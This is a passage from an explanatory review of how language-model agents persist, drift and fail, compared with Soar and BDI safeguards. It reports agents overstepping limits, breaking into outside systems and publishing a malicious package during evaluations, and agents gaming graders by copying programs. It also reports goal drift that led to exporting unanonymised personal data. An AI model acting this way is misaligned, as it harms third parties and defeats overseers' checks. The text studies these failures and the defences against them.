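The research model behaved very differently when it was allowed to give up. Anthropic replayed the run with an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, had also broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent may keep going partly because it has no permitted way to fail.

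### Why this was not goal drift

Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. Mythos 5 pursued the same flag from its first action to its last, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measures only departure from the assigned goal. But it was too persistent, keeping to a plan long after it had good reason to reconsider and accepting serious harm to others in order to finish.

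This also exposes a weakness in older commitment rules such as Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule, which works only if the agent forms its beliefs fairly. An agent that interprets every warning as permission to continue will never meet its own condition for stopping. In the 2026 incidents, the models' commitment to the task seems to have influenced what they concluded about their surroundings.

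A change that reduces one fault may increase the other, so it matters which fault an agent has. Telling an agent that it has one and only one goal reduced drift in the investment test, but it is hard to see how that would have helped Mythos 5.

The evidence has limits. Anthropic was investigating its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, first disclosed three of the incidents and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It has since published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The models were also running without the usual safeguards and had instructions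 to attack something, which is far from ordinary use.

### Failures that come from training

Some faults have no close counterpart in the older systems because they come from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Training can therefore strengthen a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Developers call this reward hacking, or gaming the grader.

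The closest older case is probably Soar's use of a rough scoring rule in the missionaries puzzle, where chunking turned the rule's mistakes into permanent knowledge. But a programmer could read and rewrite the faulty Soar rules, while nobody can edit a language model's habits in the same way because they are spread across billions of numbers.

An agent asked to rebuild a program can game the task by copying the original, because the automatic tests check whether the new program behaves like the old one. Salle and colleagues found forbidden shortcuts in most of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheating in their experiments began before the first summary, so forgetting the rules doesn't explain why it started. Their study doesn't trace the behaviour to training, but Anthropic says that it is working to remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour, and that reward hacking becomes harder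 to reduce as models advance.

Training can also give a model values that conflict with its instructions, a new form of goal interference. In older agents, the conflict was usually between goals that a programmer or user had supplied. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to skip an extra login check, putting speed ahead of security. The code contained comments in favor of keeping the check.

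GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule in this experiment, but Haiku showed a similar preference for security over convenience in another experiment.

Anyone who can add a comment to the code can exploit an agent's preference for security checks by inventing a security concern, even though many people would sympathise with that preference. The drift went the other way in one case, when comments led Grok Code Fast 1 to export personal data without anonymising it. The codebases were small, and the researchers had designed the rules to force a choice between two values, so the rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary programming.

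Biased reasoning may also come from training, but Anthropic found no single cause for it. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it, which may explain why newer Claude models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would do on a real network.

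Agents vary just as much in how well they handle summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model that Salle and colleagues tested, lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a task of reproducing research papers, frequent summaries reduced GPT-5.3-Codex's score from about 0.60 to 0.38 but made little difference to the other two models' scores. Newer models may write better summaries, although the researchers could not rule out training with longer contexts as the cause.

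## Which of the old remedies work for language-model agents?

Many of the older safeguards now have counterparts in the software around language models. Researchers have tested a few of these by running the same agent with and without them. Others are product features whose makers publish no test results, or proposals that nobody has fully built yet.

### Limits on steps and repetition

Soar stops an agent whose goal stack grows too deep. Some of today's coding agents instead limit how long they keep trying. In Kiro, a coding tool, a user can set a goal such as changing how a program handles logins and making sure all its tests pass. The agent plans, edits the code and checks the result against criteria derived from the user's wording. If the check fails, it tries again, up to a default limit of five rounds. It also stops if it keeps failing in the same way, and reports what it tried. According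 to Kiro's documentation, a vague goal such as "improve the code" may keep the agent going longer than necessary.

Qoder's *Goal Command Reference* describes a looser limit. The agent pauses after 100 turns unless the user has chosen another number, and resuming it allows another 100. The software stores the goal, its status (active, paused or complete) and the number of turns used, so a crash doesn't erase them. It has no separate status for a goal that the agent believes is impossible, whereas a single-minded BDI agent would drop such a goal.

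An agent that checks its own work needs some limit on the checking. Wray and colleagues point out that a model's review of its last answer may be as unreliable as the answer, so the review may need reviewing too, and in the worst case this never ends. Soar's endless substates had a similar structure.

These limits count attempts, so they can catch an agent that repeats itself without going deeper, which Soar's depth limit can't. If each action counted as one turn, Qoder's default would have paused Claude Mythos 5 long before it published its malicious package. But it would also have paused an agent that had spent 100 turns on useful work, and a pause helps only if somebody checks what the agent is doing before resuming it. Neither company reports how often its agents reach the limit. Their documentation is good evidence that developers consider such limits necessary, but not that they have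 chosen the right numbers.

### Does it help to commit?

Wray and colleagues compare agents by looking for cognitive design patterns, which are solutions that recur across different architectures. In one such pattern, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders whether to keep it, drop it or make it a candidate again. The candidates are operators in Soar and possible intentions in BDI agents.

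In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then acts, with no separate commitment step in between. Wray and colleagues expect that once agents make explicit commitments, they will also need rules for abandoning them, especially because chat models tend to resist major changes of direction in the text they are writing. They left open whether adding a commitment step to ReAct would improve its results.

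Mehta and Datta (2026) come close to answering this question in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They gave a ReAct agent 100 questions that required it to look up evidence, and ran each question ten times. At the third step, one version of the agent got an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing, another got neutral text of the same length, and a third got nothing. They measured variation by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the average number of steps.

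| | Nothing added | Neutral text | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Correct answers | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28 per cent compared with the neutral text. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant, and accuracy did not improve. At best, the instruction made the agent more predictable. Mehta and Datta also found that stable behaviour did not guarantee a correct answer.

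This was a weak form of commitment because the software didn't store the chosen strategy or give the agent a rule for dropping it. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes something closer to a BDI agent. The software continues with an adopted plan unless a trigger fires, such as new evidence or a risk above a set limit. Fan and Lan propose storing the goal with its rationale, the conditions for continuing and the events that should prompt reconsideration. Neither proposal comes with a test.

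### How long to keep a plan

There is better evidence on how often an agent should make a new plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a language model play Crafter, a survival game on a grid, and search a network that was mostly hidden from it. Different versions made a new plan before every action, every two, four or eight actions, or never. In both tasks, planning at intermediate intervals worked best.

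The games paused while the model planned, so slowness does not explain why the constant planner did worse. In the network search, the constant planner doubled back more than any other version, which suggests that it wasted steps switching between plans. Cautious agents in the Tileworld may have done worse for the same reason.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it usually planned always or never. Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues first trained a smaller model to imitate 1,024 games in which a larger one had planned at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for the length of its plans. The resulting agent did better than one trained in the same way on games with the plans removed. Without the imitation stage, trying to learn when to plan made the agent worse. Even the successful agent carried out only 20 per cent of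 its plans to the end. It replaced another 41 per cent for good reason, according to a language model used as a judge.

How far ahead an agent should plan also depends on what it knows. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared agents that planned all the way to the goal, guessing whatever they couldn't see, with agents that planned only from what they had observed. Both kinds usually solved a similar share of problems. In a search through unfamiliar rooms, the guessing agents made far more failed moves but needed fewer model calls, about 40 per cent fewer if they had statistics on how the rooms were usually arranged and modestly fewer if they didn't.

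The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40 per cent reflects better information as well as longer plans. The statistics were also accurate, and Huang and colleagues found that models treated them almost as facts, so an agent given misleading ones might do much worse. A failed move does no harm in a simulated room, but a robot carrying something fragile should probably make the shorter plans.

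Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out what an agent should do when part of its plan breaks. Repair is best for shallow damage, a fresh plan for deep damage, and giving up when even a fresh plan isn't worth its cost. The amount of damage depends on how the steps rely on each other. If one randomly chosen step breaks, the average number of steps the agent has to recheck is

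1 + R/n

where *n* is the number of steps and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. In a single chain of 12 steps, *R* is 66, so the agent has to recheck 6.5 steps on average. If the same 12 steps form three separate chains of four, *R* is 18 and the average is only 2.5. An agent with the single chain should therefore switch to a fresh plan after fewer breakages.

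Tewari also proves that if making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep a damaged one is that others rely on it, as a person might after approving it. Yet the Crafter game agent did better by keeping its plans for a while, even though nobody relied on them. This apparent conflict probably arises because Tewari's main model assumes that when replanning succeeds, the new plan is the best one available. A language model's new plan may be worse than its old one, or different enough to waste the work already done. Tewari checked the theory with calculations, not by running agents.

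### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Soar removes a substate when a fact it relied on changes. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar safeguard to agents that search the web over many steps and write a report. The software records the agent's sources, claims, plans and drafts, and how they depend on one another. Before the agent accepts a claim, a separate language model estimates how hard it would be to undo the consequences if the claim proved false. If the risk is too high, the software blocks the claim, and the agent can gather more evidence. If later evidence overturns an accepted claim, the software withdraws the claim and anything that depended only on it.

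This is closer to the method Soar's developers abandoned than to the one they adopted, because it keeps conclusions that have independent support. In the flight simulator, the abandoned method at least doubled an agent's running time. Here the extra checks added only 14 per cent, probably because keeping records takes very little computation compared with running a language model.

Abaskohi and colleagues compared the agent with and without the added software on two sets of 100 research tasks. With the software, the share of expected findings that the agent found was 3.6 percentage points higher, and more of what it reported was correct, as a proportion. In tests with three kinds of starting belief, the average share of accepted claims that later evidence overturned fell from 34 per cent to 14 per cent.

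The developers got these results on their own system, using the best of a few settings they tried. They didn't check whether the record of dependencies was accurate. Soar builds its record from the facts its rules tested, while this system relies partly on a model's account, which may leave something out.

### Turning a failure into a subgoal

Fan and Lan propose a way to give language-model agents something like Soar's impasses. Suppose a coding agent's tests fail because a database has refused its password. Their proposal would work roughly like this:

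1. The software classifies the failure, in this case as missing access and not as a bug in the code.
2. It freezes the state of the main task and opens a separate workspace where the agent can look for a solution, with limits on what it may change.
3. The workspace returns a result in a fixed form, such as the name of the setting that holds the test password. The software checks the result before the main task uses it.
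4. The software saves a lesson for next time, together with the conditions under which it applies.

Separate systems already perform most of these steps. PALADIN chooses a recovery according to the type of tool error, Shepherd lets an agent return to an earlier point and try another branch, and Reflexion saves lessons from failed attempts. Fan and Lan found no system that combines all four steps.

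There are two reasons to combine these remedies. An attempted recovery can alter the main task before the diagnosis is confirmed, and a saved lesson may omit the conditions that made it safe. Soar's rule about the missionary crossing alone was wrong because it omitted such conditions. Classifying failures may also matter for safety, since an agent that treats a refused password as an ordinary obstacle might look for someone else's password.

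The main difficulty is detecting the failure. A language model doesn't reach impasses as Soar does, so the software needs an outside signal such as an error message or a failed test. A wrong step that produces no error goes undetected.

Saved lessons may also bring back old problems. Wray and colleagues note that Reflexion's lessons help with later attempts at the same task but hardly at all with other tasks. Much the same happened when R1-Soar moved from one computer order to the next. They also predict that as agents store more lessons, finding the right one will start to take too much work, as matching rules did in Soar.

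Fan and Lan found that developers often reinvented the old mechanisms independently, which is some evidence that the old problems were real. It doesn't show that the old solutions work, and Fan and Lan say they make no claim about performance. They also had no independent check on how they classified the systems.

Their method at least allowed for evidence against their claims. They first listed six combinations of mechanisms that they thought modern systems lacked, then dropped one after finding that a system called GraSP already had it. They also state in advance what would count against the impasse proposal, including wrong diagnoses, damage to the main task and no reduction in repeated failures.

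### Language models inside older architectures

Another option is to keep the old architecture and have a language model supply its knowledge. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues did this with Soar in *NL2GenSym* (2025). One model turns a description of a problem into Soar rules, Soar runs them, and another model reads the record of the run and suggests corrections. They tested the system on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. Soar stopped any run that passed 500,000 decisions, and they counted that run as a failure.

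| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decisions when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example and no corrections | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example and no corrections | 66% | 20,670 |
| Full system with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14 |
| Full system with Qwen-Max | 91% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged 8 decisions, and the full system came close to that. But the hand-written rules were deliberately basic, and a competent Soar programmer would have improved them. They solved every puzzle outside the hardest group, while the full system missed a few. The full system's advantage came entirely from the 30 hardest puzzles, where its success rate with Qwen-Max was 87 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the hand-written rules.

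One of the best sets of rules forbade any move that led back to an earlier state, much like the guards Soar's developers had written by hand. Without the model that suggested corrections, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the long searches returned. This suggests that feedback from running the rules mattered more than the model's first attempt. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are far simpler than real work and that the repeated corrections take a lot of computation.

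A formal planner doesn't always help. Huang and colleagues also had models describe a problem in a formal language and leave the planning to a classical planner. In simulated household tasks, many more attempts failed this way than when the model wrote the plan itself.

BDI hybrids usually give the language model a narrower job. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a simulated child who talks to trainee helpline counsellors. BDI rules control the conversation, while a language model interprets what the trainee writes and phrases the replies. Adding the model made the child more believable and improved trainees' attitudes. There was weaker evidence that it made trainees more engaged. These results are about the quality of the conversation and don't show how well the agent kept to its goals.

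Much less work uses BDI rules to decide when a language model should drop a goal. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) counts 62 relevant works. Of these, 51 focus on generating plans, and only a few of those 51 produce plans in a strict symbolic form. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) reports that little work so far has built language models into the established tools for programming agents.

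### The case against borrowing

The most serious objection to reusing the old remedies is that they relied on goals that software could read. A goal in Soar's working memory directly affects which rules match, so changing the goal changes what the agent does. A language model may write down a plan, but the model's next action may depend on something else.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a grid world to study how agents represent information, report it and act on it. In the Mythos 5 replays, stronger evidence changed what the model wrote about its target but hardly changed how often it went ahead. A rule that waits for an agent to say its goal is wrong could therefore fail even when the agent says so.

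Fan and Lan's answer is to have the model propose actions while separate software stores the goal, the budget and any failures, and decides whether to allow each action. The software can do this without access to the model's real reasons, but it has to recognise harmful actions, which was easier with older agents. The Procedural Reasoning System could only prompt an astronaut to turn a switch, whereas an agent that writes its own programs has no fixed list of actions to check. Restricting such an agent's tools and network access would help, but would also make it less useful.

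Fan and Lan also acknowledge that saving a goal in a labelled field isn't enough. If the field contains ordinary language, its meaning depends on how a model next interprets it. The goal constrains the agent only if some event, such as a failed check, makes the software act on it.

Training may help agents act on plans. After reinforcement learning, Paglieri and colleagues' agent followed human-written plans more reliably, and with those plans it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it never managed alone. However, when the researchers increased the penalty for planning, the agent wrote fewer plans and did almost as well. They suggest that it had begun to plan internally, where nobody can read or edit the plan. They argue that written plans are still useful because people can use them to direct the agent.

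Hand-built safeguards can still help as models improve, although better models may need them less. In the investment test, newer models drifted far less than older ones, even without a goal stack or a commitment rule. But in Abaskohi and colleagues' main set of research tasks, the added software increased the share of expected findings from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent with GPT-4o and from 36.5 to 40.3 per cent with the much stronger GPT-5.4. The gains were similar in percentage points, but GPT-5.4's was smaller in proportion to what the model found alone. This may not hold for every later model or safeguard, so it is sensible to test each safeguard again when the model changes.

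### Which remedies hold up

The table sorts the remedies by how well they carry over to language-model agents, and includes a few from the tests of current agents described earlier. "Helpful" means the remedy helped in at least one test, often a narrow one.

| Old remedy | Version for language models | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a plan for several steps | Replan at intervals, or train the agent to choose when | Tested and helpful |
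| Withdraw conclusions when their basis changes | Record what each claim depends on | Tested and helpful |
| Drop a goal that has become impossible | Tell the agent that it may give up without penalty | Tested and helpful, in replays of one incident |
| Limit depth and repetition | Cap rounds or turns, and stop on repeated failures | Plausible; in use without published comparisons |
| Commit explicitly, with rules for dropping the goal | Store the goal with its conditions | Plausible but untested; a prompt alone didn't improve accuracy |
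| Create a substate at an impasse | Classify the failure and solve it in a separate workspace | Plausible but untested as a whole |
| Detect missing knowledge from a failed decision | None without an outside signal | Depends on a feature that language models lack |
| Learn a rule from an exact record of the reasoning | A model's own account of what mattered | Depends on a feature that language models lack |
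| Predict conflicts from the effects of every plan | None if the agent invents its plans as it goes | Depends on a feature that language models lack |

The last three remedies worked because the architecture had complete access to the information they needed. Soar could trace which facts had led to a result, and a BDI agent could summarise the effects of its plans because a programmer had written all the plans beforehand. A language model's weights provide no comparable trace, and an agent that writes a new program for each task has no complete list of plans to summarise.

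A hybrid can restore this access only for the part of the job that runs inside the older architecture. In the water-jug system, Soar can show which rule led to each move but not why the language model wrote that rule.
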